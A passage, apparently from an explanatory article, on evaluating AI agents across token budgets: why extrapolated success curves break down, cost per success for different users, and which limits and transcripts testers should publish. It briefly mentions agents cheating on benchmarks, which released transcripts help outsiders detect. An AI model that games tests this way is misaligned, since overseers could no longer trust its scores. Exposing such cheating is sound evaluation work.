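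Extending a curve beyond the tested budget takes less compute than running longer tests, but the result is uncertain. The straight line through AISI's example, with 5% success at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, would give a negative success rate below about 1 million tokens and a rate above 100% beyond about 400 billion. The pattern can therefore hold only over a limited range, and the tested points don't show where it ends. AISI suggests that evaluators may need better methods for predicting long runs from short ones. Until they have them, forecasts should not replace tests of dangerous abilities.

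The most an attacker could spend is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Suppose a success is worth $50 to a small business and checking is free. The business makes about $33 per success with Agent B and loses about $17 with Agent A. If each check costs $5, the business loses money on both. A spy agency that values the same success at $1 million could profitably use either. METR describes a measure that subtracts the cost of using an agent from the value of its results, but testers then have to decide what a success is worth, which varies by user.

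McFadyen and colleagues therefore want testers to examine results at high budgets, which show what a rich and determined user could achieve, and at low budgets, which show what almost anyone could. They recommend comparing models of different generations at the same budgets, over a wide range.

### What to publish with a score

McFadyen and colleagues found no stated token limit for most of the published results they checked. AISI asks testers to report limits on tokens, turns, money and time, so that readers can tell an incapable model from one whose limits were too low. Irregular recommends giving token counts as well as dollar costs, because a success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Testers can publish these details without running extra attempts.

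Releasing transcripts takes more work, but some leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have started to do it. Outsiders can then look for cheating and broken tools. If the transcripts also record when each attempt succeeded and what it cost, readers can calculate cost per success using what they pay to check a result. For the two agents here, a reader who pays $1 per check would choose B, and one who pays $10 would choose A.
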